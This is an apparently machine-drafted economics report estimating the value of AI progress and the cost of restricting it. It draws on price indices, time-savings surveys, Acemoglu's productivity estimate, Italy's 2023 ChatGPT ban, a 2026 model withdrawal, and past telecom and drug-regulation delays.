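Dividing by a score makes sense only if zero on the scale means no capability, and this scale has no natural zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes GPT-5 look 15 percent better. Subtracting 100 from every score would make it look 67 percent better. The preliminary draft may also contain an error, because the score growth it reports would increase the fall to only about 31 percent.

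### Tokens and completed tasks

People want finished tasks, and newer models often use far more tokens to complete one, so *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost of running an entire benchmark. Among models with the best combinations of price and performance, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. On the science questions, it fell by a factor of 31 for the highest scores but only 1.7 for the lowest.

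Over the same period, the cost of running the newest frontier models rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. This can happen even as the price of older levels of performance falls sharply, because companies use more computing power to set new records. A buyer who always wants the best model may therefore see her bills rise.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for wrong answers, by dividing the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. If an attempt costs 10 cents and one in five succeeds, a correct answer costs 50 cents on average. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the lowest available cost of a correct answer halved every 2.6 months on one set of competition mathematics problems and every 7.1 months on a harder set.

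Zhu found no clear fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task. Depending on the method, the estimates range from a yearly fall of 0.58 in logs to a yearly rise of 0.79, and every interval includes zero. Zhu had to apply token counts from July or August 2026 to all earlier months. Better data could still show a large fall, but the 40 percent fall in the price per token doesn't establish that completed work got cheaper.

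| Study | What it prices | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bontadini and colleagues | Tokens of new frontier models, divided by score | 2023–2026 | 38.5% (1.6-fold) |
| Zhu | Tokens at constant capability | 2025–2026 | 40% (1.7-fold) |
| OECD | Tokens at constant quality | 2024–2026 | about 50% (2-fold) |
| Erol and colleagues | A correct answer in competition mathematics | 2024–2025 | 69–96% (3- to 25-fold) |
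| Gundlach and colleagues | A given benchmark score | 2024–2025 | 80–90% (5- to 10-fold) |
| Korinek and McKelvey | Cheapest tokens in each tier, adjusted for length | 2023–2025 | 94% (16-fold) |
| Epoch AI | Cheapest tokens at a given score | 2021–2025 | 89–99.9% (9- to 900-fold) |

### From a price fall to a saving

Suppose buyers spend $10 billion a year on AI services, and the quality-adjusted price then falls by 40 percent. They can buy the same services for $6 billion, so they gain at least $4 billion a year. In general, the gain is at least

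spending at the old prices × (1 − new price ÷ old price)

The interval around Zhu's estimate gives $1 billion to $5.9 billion. On $10 billion of spending, a tenfold fall in price would save $9 billion, and a 900-fold fall would save nearly $10 billion. Estimates of the price fall that differ 90-fold therefore change this saving by only about a tenth, because the saving cannot exceed the original spending.

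The calculation has to start from spending before the price fall. Suppose buyers still spend $10 billion afterward. At the old prices, their new purchases would have cost $16.7 billion. The $6.7 billion difference is an upper limit on the gain, because buyers would not have bought that much at the old prices. The true gain lies between $4 billion and $6.7 billion.

Part of the buyers' gain may also be a loss for AI companies, if prices fall because competition cuts into profits. Gundlach and colleagues find that competition contributed less to the fall in prices than technical progress did. They estimate that better algorithms alone cut costs by a factor of about three each year, so most of the fall reflects real savings.

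Bontadini and colleagues estimate that developers and companies worldwide spent about $20 billion in 2025 on direct access to models. This allows a rough estimate of what a frontier freeze would cost these buyers. If a one-year freeze prevented a 40 percent fall in price, they would be losing at least $8 billion a year by the end of it, at 2025 volumes. The loss during the year itself would be a little over $4 billion, because the gap between the frozen price and the price without a freeze would start at zero. But a freeze from January to July 2026 would have cost them nothing on this measure, since Zhu's index didn't fall in those months.

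The loss also depends on whether the freeze allows new small models. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini account for about two thirds of the index's drop in September 2025, and GPT-4.1 nano for a similar share of the drop in May. All three were cheaper versions within their model families. If companies could still release models like these at existing levels of capability, buyers would still get much of the fall in prices. But developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, so a long freeze could slow progress in small models too.

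### What the saving leaves out

Like the demand-curve formula, a price index gives no weight to free use, so it misses what most consumers gain when their free chatbot improves. Zhu's index also leaves out paid consumer subscriptions and AI inside other products. Because it measures capability by benchmarks, it doesn't capture the better style that LMArena voters valued.

A new model can also be very valuable without moving the index. Suppose a developer launches the most capable model yet and charges what the existing price line predicts for that capability. The regression shows no change, because capability hasn't become cheaper. This could happen with a model like Fable 5. A firm whose project fails on every older model may still gain far more from the new one than the extra price it pays.

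When no earlier model could do a task, there is no old price to compare with. Cost-of-pass is then infinite, so Erol and colleagues cap it at the cost of hiring a human expert. On the harder mathematics problems, a correct answer cost $14.01 on average using GPT-4o or an expert, whichever was cheaper. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's newer o3-mini lowered the average to $2.03. This saves about $12 per problem for anyone who would otherwise have hired the expert. Someone who would have left the problem unsolved gains less, because the answer was worth less than $14.01 to them.

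If no human could do the task either, even this cap is missing, and analysts have to estimate the value from what people would pay. Mobile phones posed the same problem for price indices. Korinek and McKelvey cite Hausman's finding that leaving them out made official US telecommunications inflation about 2.3 percentage points a year too high.

### Rules that make an existing service more expensive

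The method works best for a safety rule that raises the price of a service people already buy. Suppose buyers spend $10 billion a year on services, and a government rule requiring companies to monitor requests for signs of misuse raises the price by 5 percent. Buyers could keep everything they had by paying another $500 million, so they lose at most that much. If they respond by buying 5 percent less, they lose at least $475 million, the extra cost of what they still buy. The two limits are close because the price change is small and nothing disappears from the market.

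A rule can also raise the cost of finished work without changing the price per token. Suppose an attempt at a task costs 10 cents and succeeds 80 percent of the time, so each success costs 12.5 cents on average. If a new filter blocks some harmless requests and lowers the success rate to 76 percent, each success costs 13.2 cents, about 5 percent more. This calculation applies only if a blocked user can succeed by trying again. If the filter always blocks her subject, her cost per success with that model is infinite, and her loss depends on how well another model or a human expert could do the work.

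## What time saved and output gained can show

Using a free chatbot takes time that people could spend on something else, and economists can treat that time as the chatbot's price. At work, where AI mostly saves time, economists can value the hours saved or the extra output.

### Time as the price of a free service

Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow valued the internet in 2006 by the time people spent on it. Americans spent only about 0.2 percent of their budgets on internet access in 2004, but about 10 percent of their leisure time online. They priced an hour online at the person's wage, so the same hour costs a lawyer who earns $100 an hour five times as much as it costs a shop assistant who earns $20.

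A higher wage makes all leisure more expensive, but especially activities that take a lot of time and little money. If well-paid people spend less of their free time browsing and more of it in restaurants, economists can use the difference to measure how strongly demand for the internet responds to the price of time. They can then draw a demand curve for internet use, even though nobody pays for it by the hour.

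Suppose someone whose time is worth $20 an hour spends seven hours a week online for pleasure. That time is worth $7,280 a year. If the elasticity is 1.5, the straight-line formula gives a surplus of a third of this, or about $2,400. Goolsbee and Klenow estimated the surplus at about 2 percent of full income, which is what a person would earn by working every available hour. Their estimate came to several thousand dollars a year per user, about ten times what a rough calculation from spending alone would give.

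The estimate depends heavily on valuing time at the wage. If an hour of free time is worth only half the wage, perhaps because people can't get paid for an extra hour whenever they like, the surplus halves. The method also assumes that lawyers and shop assistants like the internet equally. If lawyers like it more, they stay online even though their time is valued more highly, which makes demand look less sensitive to price and the estimated surplus too large.

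In *Measuring Welfare Gains from Digital Variety* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Xijie Gao and David Nguyen apply the idea to the major apps people in China used between 2018 and 2025. The apps are free and compete for users' time, so the researchers infer the value of new apps from how much time users shift to them. They find that the growing range of apps raised consumer welfare by about 8 percent, equivalent to roughly a fifth of income growth over the period.

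How much such a shift is worth depends on how similar the apps are. A standard formula for new products is

gain = (1/s)^(1/(σ − 1)) − 1

Here s is the share of time that people still spend on the old apps, and σ measures how easily one app replaces another. If new apps take 10 percent of users' time, the gain is about 5 percent when σ is 3, but only 2 percent when σ is 6. Measuring the gain by time spent also counts compulsive use as a benefit, along with the hours of students who are on TikTok only because their classmates are.

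Time spent is a reasonable guide to the value of a chatbot that people talk to for company or fun, but it is misleading for most other uses. If a new model takes two minutes to answer a question that used to take twenty, people may spend less time with it, and a method based on time spent could record a loss.

### From hours saved to dollars

Researchers ask people how much time AI saves them at work. The main American series is by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. Each quarter they ask workers who used generative AI for their job in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. They count all other workers as saving no time. On this measure, AI saved 1.41 percent of all work hours in the last quarter of 2024, 1.81 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 2.17 percent in the second quarter of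 2026.

American employers pay roughly $16 trillion a year in wages and benefits. If a saved hour is worth what an employer pays for it, saving 2.17 percent of work hours is worth about $350 billion a year. That is about twice the $172 billion consumer surplus from the March 2026 survey.

This is a total value. The rise over the latest year, 0.36 percentage points or about $57 billion, is closer to what a frontier freeze would put at risk. The rise still overstates the loss because, according to the FRED Blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, part of it comes from wider and more frequent use.

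The answers are rough. The highest bracket is "more than 4" hours, so the researchers have to assume a figure for someone who saves fifteen. The question also holds the amount of work fixed, although people do more of a task when it gets easier. A manager who has AI write a 30-page report may say it saved her ten hours, but if she would have written only two pages without AI, the report was worth less to her than ten hours of work.

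Economists use a model of production to convert hours saved into output. In Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, users reported saving 5.4 percent of their hours, which suggested a 1.1 percent rise in productivity across the workforce. SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports a later estimate by the same team, in which savings of 1.6 percent of all hours imply a productivity gain of 1.3 percent since ChatGPT's release. Output rises by a smaller percentage than the hours saved because workers still have the same equipment and buildings. Both estimates rest on the assumption that people use the saved time to produce more.

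### Saved hours that don't become output

Workers may spend the time AI saves them on leisure instead of more work. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), a survey of a representative sample of Korean workers, found that AI reduced working time by 3.8 percent. But workers who saved more time hardly produced more than the others, because most of the saved time became leisure on the job. This leisure is a benefit that output doesn't measure, so a welfare estimate should include it. An hour of it may be worth less than the hourly wage, though, because free time at a desk is less useful than free time at home.

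Other time savings are lost to checking and fixing the AI's work. Scientific American reports on studies in which developers who used AI released more software but worked longer hours and fixed more problems afterward. Workers may overlook this extra work when they estimate how much time they saved, particularly if a colleague does the fixing. In an experiment with early 2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

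AI can also increase output that few people want. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Commits, which are saved sets of changes to the code, rose by 40 percent with tools that complete lines of code, by 140 percent once developers added agents that work alongside them, and by 180 percent once they added agents that work alone.

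Output grew much less at later stages of the work. With all three kinds of tool, the number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50 percent and the number of software releases by 30 percent. The researchers attribute this to human bottlenecks, since someone still has to review the code and decide what to release. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other.

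Suppose finished software depends equally on code and human review, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between them. If the amount of review stays fixed, doubling the code raises finished output by 21 percent, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent.

In four large app stores, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be. Still, an analyst who valued AI coding tools by the 180 percent rise in commits would overstate their benefit several times over.

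### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

Suppose a country spends $100 billion a year producing everything it consumes, including $5 billion on translation, and AI cuts the cost of translation by 20 percent. The same translations now cost $4 billion, and the freed labor and equipment can produce about $1 billion of other things. Output rises by 1 percent, which is translation's 5 percent share times the 20 percent saving. Charles Hulten proved the general rule in 1978:

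gain in productivity = share of output from the affected tasks × average cost saving on them

The rule holds for small changes in an economy that already uses its resources where they are worth most. In that case, moving a little labor from one job to another adds almost nothing, so an analyst can ignore how firms reorganize.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied this rule to the next ten years. He started from research that rated about 20 percent of tasks in the US economy as exposed to AI, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 percent of those. That leaves 4.6 percent of tasks. Early experiments found average savings in labor costs of about 27 percent. Labor is a little over half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4 percent. The result is

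0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

This is a gain in total factor productivity (output relative to all the labor and capital used) of 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.06 percent a year. In an economy of $31 trillion, it would be worth about $200 billion a year by the tenth year. Acemoglu's 2024 draft put the gain below 0.55 percent after allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn.

The arithmetic is simple, so the disagreement is mostly about the inputs:

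| Share of tasks affected | Gain if costs fall by 14.4% | Gain if costs fall by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| 20% (all exposed tasks) | 2.9% | 6.0% |

Both of Acemoglu's inputs now look low. His cost savings come from experiments with the first generation of tools, and AI's effect on commits has more than quadrupled since then. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed workers about which tasks they use AI for and found that the exposure ratings are only a rough guide to actual use.

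### Replies to Acemoglu

The economist Tyler Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that he would find a gain of about 0.7 percentage points plausible for each year rather than for the whole decade, which would make the ten-year gain about ten times as large.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a forum post, criticizes Acemoglu's estimate for covering only tasks that AI takes over or helps people do. The estimate leaves out improvements to work that machines already do, and new tasks and products, which may matter more in the long run. Hulten's rule can't easily include a new product, because there is no earlier cost from which to calculate a saving.

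*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of invention. The light bulb made workers more productive, but it stopped adding to productivity growth once every workplace had one. The electric dynamo kept improving and led to further inventions, such as new factory layouts. The microscope made research itself more productive. Acemoglu's calculation treats generative AI as a light bulb, while Baily and colleagues see features of the dynamo and the microscope in it. They give no figure for the gain and warn that economies have usually taken a long time to absorb such technologies.

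An important part of the gain from the dynamo came from reorganizing factories, and firms could still reorganize around existing AI models during a frontier freeze. The freeze would do more damage if AI resembles the microscope and better models would have sped up research.

Hulten's rule overstates the gain from AI when there is a bottleneck, as when AI greatly improves one stage of production but people still do the next at their old speed. As the improved stage gets cheaper, its share of costs shrinks, so each further improvement adds less.

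### What productivity data show

The time-savings surveys imply a productivity gain of 1.3 percent by early 2025, twice what Acemoglu expected for the whole decade. His measure also accounts for capital, but that difference can't explain so wide a gap. Either his estimate was much too low, or much of the saved time did not become output. The Korean survey and the software data suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right.

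Official statistics can't settle the matter yet. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, output per hour in US nonfarm businesses rose 2.1 percent between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualized rate of 3.6 percent for the latest quarter, but quarterly rates are erratic. SmartBrief quotes productivity growth of 1.43 percent a year from 2015 to 2019 and 2.16 percent a year from late 2022 to mid-2025.

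Productivity is growing about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than before the pandemic. This matches the gain that Cowen found plausible, but AI can account for only part of the increase. The share of hours saved rose by 0.36 points in the year to the second quarter of 2026. At the ratio Bick and colleagues use, that would add about 0.3 points to productivity growth, and less if some of the time became leisure. The effect Acemoglu predicted would be too small to detect in these data.

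Besides the value of free use, national accounts may understate gains in quality or time saved, as Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz argue in work cited in the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026). If a consultant charges the same fee for a better report, the improvement doesn't raise measured output unless statisticians adjust for quality.

### Why output gains and survey valuations can't simply be added

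Suppose a freelance designer saves five hours a month with AI and uses them for extra work that earns her $150. She also gets $20 of value from using AI at home. If a survey asks how much she would need to be paid to give up AI for a month, she should say $170. An analyst who then adds her extra $150 of output gets $320, which counts the $150 twice.

An employee with the same savings might answer differently. If her employer gets the extra work without paying her more, she may ask for only $20, and it is correct to add the employer's $150. If she spends the five hours chatting with colleagues, she may ask for $80. There is then no extra output to add, and adding her saved hours at her wage would count the leisure twice.

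This overlap could be large, since about half of the users in the March 2026 survey used AI for work. Respondents said AI supported about 20 percent of their work on average, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues didn't ask them how much of their valuation came from using it at work.

Adding the $350 billion in saved hours to the $172 billion in survey valuations gives $522 billion, but this sum may count some value twice. Suppose people who use AI at work account for 60 percent of the survey total and value it only for their jobs. If all of that value comes from the saved hours, the overlap is about $103 billion and the correct sum is about $419 billion. The yearly increases can overlap in the same way, so an analyst can't add the $57 billion rise in the value of saved hours to the rise in consumer surplus and call the sum the cost of a freeze.

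A safer method is to use the surveys to estimate what AI users gain, then add only the gains to employers, their customers and AI companies.

### Who receives the rest

Suppose a translation agency charges $1,000 for a job. AI saves the agency $200 in labor, and the agency pays the AI company $20. If competition then lowers the price to $850, the customer gains $150, the agency keeps $30 of the savings, and the AI company earns $20 minus its computing costs. A survey of chatbot users would not measure any of these gains.

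Who benefits from the saving changes over time. An agency that has just adopted AI keeps most of the saving until its rivals catch up. A restriction of a few weeks therefore falls mainly on employers, who have already agreed on prices and deadlines, while one that lasts for years falls more on customers, who miss the price cuts that competition would have brought.

The developers of a technology usually keep very little of its value. William Nordhaus, in work summarized in NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, estimated that innovators in US business since the Second World War captured about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from their innovations. They captured about 7 percent at first, but their extra profits shrank by about 20 percent a year as others copied the innovations, while everyone else continued to benefit. At a discount rate of 9 percent, for example, a profit that shrinks this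 fast is worth 9/29 as much as a constant one, which reduces the innovators' share from 7 percent to 2.2 percent.

AI companies' share of the consumer benefit also appears small. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put worldwide consumer revenue from the main chatbots at about $14.2 billion in 2025. Consumer surplus that year was an estimated $116 billion, so even if all the revenue had been profit from American users, the companies would have received only about 11 percent of the combined benefit. Business customers pay much more, and no comparable figure exists for what they gain.

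Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century and many industries, and a few companies with the best models might keep more of the benefits of AI. Any estimate of those benefits from developers' profits or share prices depends on how much the developers keep. A dollar of profit implies about $45 of total benefit if innovators capture 2.2 percent, but only $1.11 if they capture 90 percent, as Nordhaus assumed in an example that would roughly justify the rise in technology shares in the late 1990s.

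## What past bans and regulatory delays cost

When a government has already banned or delayed a product, economists can study what people lost, though they still have to estimate what would have happened without the restriction. They also know how the product turned out, which officials did not know when they restricted it.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that ChatGPT violated privacy law, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy. OpenAI restored access on April 28, after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data for training.

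The ban was a good natural experiment because it came without warning and was unrelated to how much work Italians were doing. Researchers compared the change in Italy with the change in similar countries, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose Italian programmers' weekly output falls from 100 to 97 while French programmers' output rises from 100 to 102. If Italian output would otherwise have followed the French trend, the ban reduced it by 5.

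*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses data on about 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France to measure the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Among Italian users who listed an employer, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from about 2.4 percent, but only for the first two working days. The best-known finding about the ban, that it halved Italian programmers' output, refers to this drop in releases. These users' total activity didn't change significantly, and users who listed no employer showed no effect.

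The same researchers, Kreitmeir and Raschky, replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They studied more than 36,000 programmers and found no significant change in overall output. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal over sixteen weeks and found a 6.4 percent fall during the ban.

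| Study | Period after the ban | Measure | Change in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 2 working days | Chance of publishing a release | −50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | 4 working days | Chance of any output on a given day | Not significant |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 4 weeks | Number of contributions | −6.4% |

The results of the two larger studies are closer than they seem. Bonabi and colleagues estimate a fall of 7.9 percent for the first week alone, and a fall of 2 to 4 percent is within both studies' margins of error.

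The two studies disagree about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that programmers with newer accounts became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and that project owners accepted more of their changes. They attribute this to ChatGPT's frequent wrong answers in early 2023, which beginners were slow to notice. Bonabi and colleagues found that the newest quarter of users produced 15.2 percent less during the ban and hadn't fully recovered four weeks after it. The difference in measures may explain the disagreement, since a beginner can be active on more days and still contribute less in total. Neither result is firm enough to show who would lose most from a ban today.

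Both studies average over all programmers, including those who had never tried ChatGPT, which was then four months old. Neither study measured what share of programmers used it. A 6.4 percent overall fall in output would mean that users lost about 26 percent of their output if a quarter of Italian programmers used ChatGPT, or about 13 percent if half did.

### Evasion and recovery

Many Italians tried to get around the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9 percent over the week. These figures from Kreitmeir and Raschky show interest in evasion, but not how many people got back into ChatGPT.

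Bonabi and colleagues argue that evasion did not distort their results much, because they get similar estimates from the first week alone, when few people would have set up a VPN. But search interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day, which suggests that evasion began early. If many programmers kept using ChatGPT, the measured fall understates the loss that an effective ban would cause.

Some programmers also had other AI tools. GitHub Copilot, which completes code, still worked. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the chatbots Claude and Bard did too, but Bonabi and colleagues point out that neither had launched in Italy yet. To test whether people switched to Copilot, they compared projects in programming languages that it fully supported with projects in other languages. Output fell by 5.2 percent in the first group and 8.5 percent in the second. They treat these results as similar,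 but one would expect a smaller drop in the first group if some people had switched, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule that out.

How quickly the effect faded is also unclear. In the 2023 paper it was gone by the third working day. Bonabi and colleagues estimate that output fell by 7.9, 2.9, 0.7 and 7.4 percent in the four weeks of the ban, with a margin of error of six to nine points on each estimate. The shrinking falls over the first three weeks look like people adapting, but the larger fall in the fourth week doesn't fit that explanation. Output returned to normal after the ban ended.

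### What the ban did to firms

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, sorted Italian companies by how much of their employees' work ChatGPT could do or speed up, and compared their share prices with those of similar companies elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the more exposed companies lost about 9 percent of their market value relative to the less exposed ones. Smaller and newer companies lost more.

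The 9 percent loss is too large to be the value of the work lost in those four weeks. If a company is worth fifteen times its yearly profit, losing all its profit for four weeks would lower its value by about 0.5 percent. The larger loss makes sense only if investors expected lasting damage, for example from further regulation, or if something else was pushing these shares down. The loss didn't reverse in the two months after ChatGPT came back, which fits either explanation.

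The 9 percent is also a difference between two groups of companies, and some of it could be a gain for the less exposed group. Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant change in the total value of the Italian stock market. They suggest that the ban may have protected large established companies from smaller rivals. *Boardwalk Empire* (2024) says the same team found a market-wide loss of about 2.5 percent, but their October 2023 paper doesn't support that figure.

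The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on financial analysts. Analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between the buying and selling prices of Italian shares widened. Trading therefore cost more even for people who had never used ChatGPT, a loss that surveys of AI users would not measure.

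Jeremy Bertomeu, quoted by WashU (2023), criticized the regulator for acting without consultation or a cost-benefit analysis. Such an analysis would have had little evidence to draw on in March 2023, however. The regulator knew that OpenAI had recently exposed some users' chat histories, but nobody had yet measured what ChatGPT was worth to Italians. The studies available now cover only the costs, not the value of the age checks and privacy rights that Italy obtained.

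### The nineteen days without Fable 5

Italy lost the only major chatbot most people there had used, whereas Anthropic's customers lost its best model in June 2026 but kept the second best. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 users of Opus 4.8. The main measure was the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that were merged into the project within a week.

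Of the pull requests in which these programmers credited Claude, 82 percent named Fable while it was available, and 75 percent named Opus 4.8 during the withdrawal. The share of pull requests accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable than without it (interval −1.4 to +4.3). The programmers didn't slow down during the withdrawal either. Each opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable's release, 5.0 during the withdrawal and 5.2 after it.

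These results support the view that most users of a withdrawn model fall back on its predecessor and lose little. But the acceptance rate is a crude measure. About 93 percent of the group's pull requests were already being accepted within a week before Fable came out, so even a perfect model could have raised the rate by only about seven percentage points. In a sample that Hua checked, the programmers themselves had accepted 95 percent of the changes, usually within half an hour. The rate also wouldn't show whether Fable saved someone two hours or wrote code that broke less often later. And the data come from public projects, which leave out most of the work that companies pay for.

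After Fable returned, the same programmers named it in only 27 percent of their pull requests. Some had probably found that Opus was good enough. Usage limits and extra charges probably put off others, so the low share doesn't mean the model was worthless to them.

Traffic data are harder to interpret. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of tokens on OpenRouter fell from 20.7 percent in the week of Fable's launch to 17.6 percent in the last full week of the withdrawal. But total traffic was growing, and Anthropic's own traffic was still higher in that last week (about 5.6 trillion tokens) than in the week before the launch (4.6 trillion). GLM-5.2, a strong and cheap Chinese model, came out four days into the withdrawal and soon had 6.7 percent of traffic. It would have taken customers from Anthropic even without the withdrawal.

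The loss may have been almost zero for some kinds of work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found that Fable 5 scored about the same on business case studies as Sonnet 4.6, a smaller and older Anthropic model.

No published study appears to have measured how much the withdrawal harmed consumers, companies working on private code, or the security teams that lost access to Mythos 5. The harm to security teams could have been large if they left serious vulnerabilities unfixed for two weeks. It is also hard to judge what the government knew, because, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern.

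Chatbot outages are shorter natural experiments. Researchers have used them mainly to study behavior, and none of the studies described here estimates a value in dollars. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that stock trading volume falls when ChatGPT is down. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* analyzes Reddit users' reactions to an outage in December 2024 and describes emotional attachment as well as practical reliance. *Researchers Studied What Happens When You Take ChatGPT Away* reports on ten office workers who kept diaries over four days without chatbots and got stuck on tasks they normally did with AI.

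### Telephone services that arrived late

Hausman's 1997 study of American telecommunications gives the standard estimate of what regulatory delay costs consumers. It covers two services that were technically possible years before people could buy them.

The first was voice messaging, an answering service run by the telephone company. AT&T wanted to offer it around 1980, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refused to allow it. The settlement that broke up AT&T then kept the local telephone companies out of the business until the late 1980s. The second was the mobile phone. AT&T proposed a cellular network in 1971, and the first American one opened in Chicago in 1983, four years after Japan's.

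Hausman valued voice messaging and mobile phones with the demand-curve method from his cereal study. He estimated that by 1994 voice messaging was worth about $1.3 billion a year to consumers and mobile phones up to about $50 billion, and that each had been delayed by roughly a decade. The $50 billion is an upper estimate for 1994, so multiplying it by ten years to get $500 billion may not give the true cost of the mobile phone delay.

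The $500 billion estimate would be right only if the FCC's delay set back every stage of the mobile phone's development by ten years, so that Americans had in 1994 what they would otherwise have had in 1984. But phones became cheap and light largely because computer chips did, and chips kept improving during the delay. The first handheld phone cost almost $4,000. The United States had about 340,000 subscribers at the end of 1985, compared with 24 million at the end of 1994. At the 1994 value of about $2,100 a year per subscriber, the 1985 subscribers would gain about $700 million a year. If an earlier launch would mainly have added more years like 1985, the delay cost several billion dollars in total. The early subscribers probably valued the phone unusually highly, which would raise that figure, but not to $500 billion.

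The cost of a frontier freeze depends mostly on this same question about catching up, which is still not fully settled for the mobile phone after forty years.

In the 1970s the FCC could have known that the technology worked and that some people would pay for it, but not how many. In a widely quoted forecast from around 1980, the consulting firm McKinsey told AT&T to expect about 900,000 American mobile phones by 2000, when the actual number was more than 100 million. A cost-benefit analysis at the time would have put the cost of delay at a tiny fraction of Hausman's figure. But the case for waiting was also weaker than it is for a safety rule, because the FCC was worried about monopoly and about which companies should get scarce radio frequencies, not about a danger to anyone's life.

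### Drugs that patients waited for

Drug approval is a closer parallel, because approving a drug and delaying it can both kill people. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked, in addition to showing that it was safe. In a 1973 study, Sam Peltzman examined whether patients were better off as a result.

Companies introduced more than 40 drugs with new active ingredients a year before the law and about 16 a year afterward. Peltzman used past sales to estimate the demand for new drugs, and counted the lost surplus on the missing ones as the cost of the law. The benefit was the money that patients no longer wasted on drugs that didn't work. He reasoned that if this waste had been large, doctors before 1962 would have tried new drugs, been disappointed and stopped prescribing them. He found little sign of this. He concluded that the law's net cost to patients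 was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all their drug spending.

The weak point is the assumption that the law caused the whole fall in new drugs. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas later compared the United States with Britain, which had lighter regulation. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Some of the American decline must have had other causes, such as companies running out of easy discoveries. If the British fall shows what would have happened anyway, the American rules only halved the number of new drugs per dollar.

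A 1992 change in the opposite direction provides a better test. Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies fees to hire reviewers, and in return the agency had to meet deadlines. Approval times fell from around two years to around one by the end of the decade. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster access was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies together, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

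They compared this with the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. If faster review caused all of that harm, it led to at most 56,000 lost years of life. Faster review therefore appears to have done much more good than harm, even on assumptions that favor caution.

However, the harm in this comparison comes from estimates of how many people the withdrawn drugs killed, while the benefit is inferred from drug sales. Philipson and colleagues converted those sales into years of life at about $100,000 each, without counting patients who lived longer. Counting only withdrawn drugs also leaves out the harm from drugs that stayed on the market with dangers that took years to discover. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a review deadline had several times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, which suggests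 that reviewers sometimes rushed.

### Thalidomide and practolol

Thalidomide is the best-known case in which delaying a drug's approval was right. A German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women in dozens of countries took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 an American company, Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell it in the United States. The law gave the FDA sixty days to object. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the sixty days each time. In November 1961 the German company withdrew the drug because it was causing severe birth defects. More than 10,000 children were affected worldwide, but only 17 recorded cases were in the United States, where Richardson-Merrell had handed out samples for testing.

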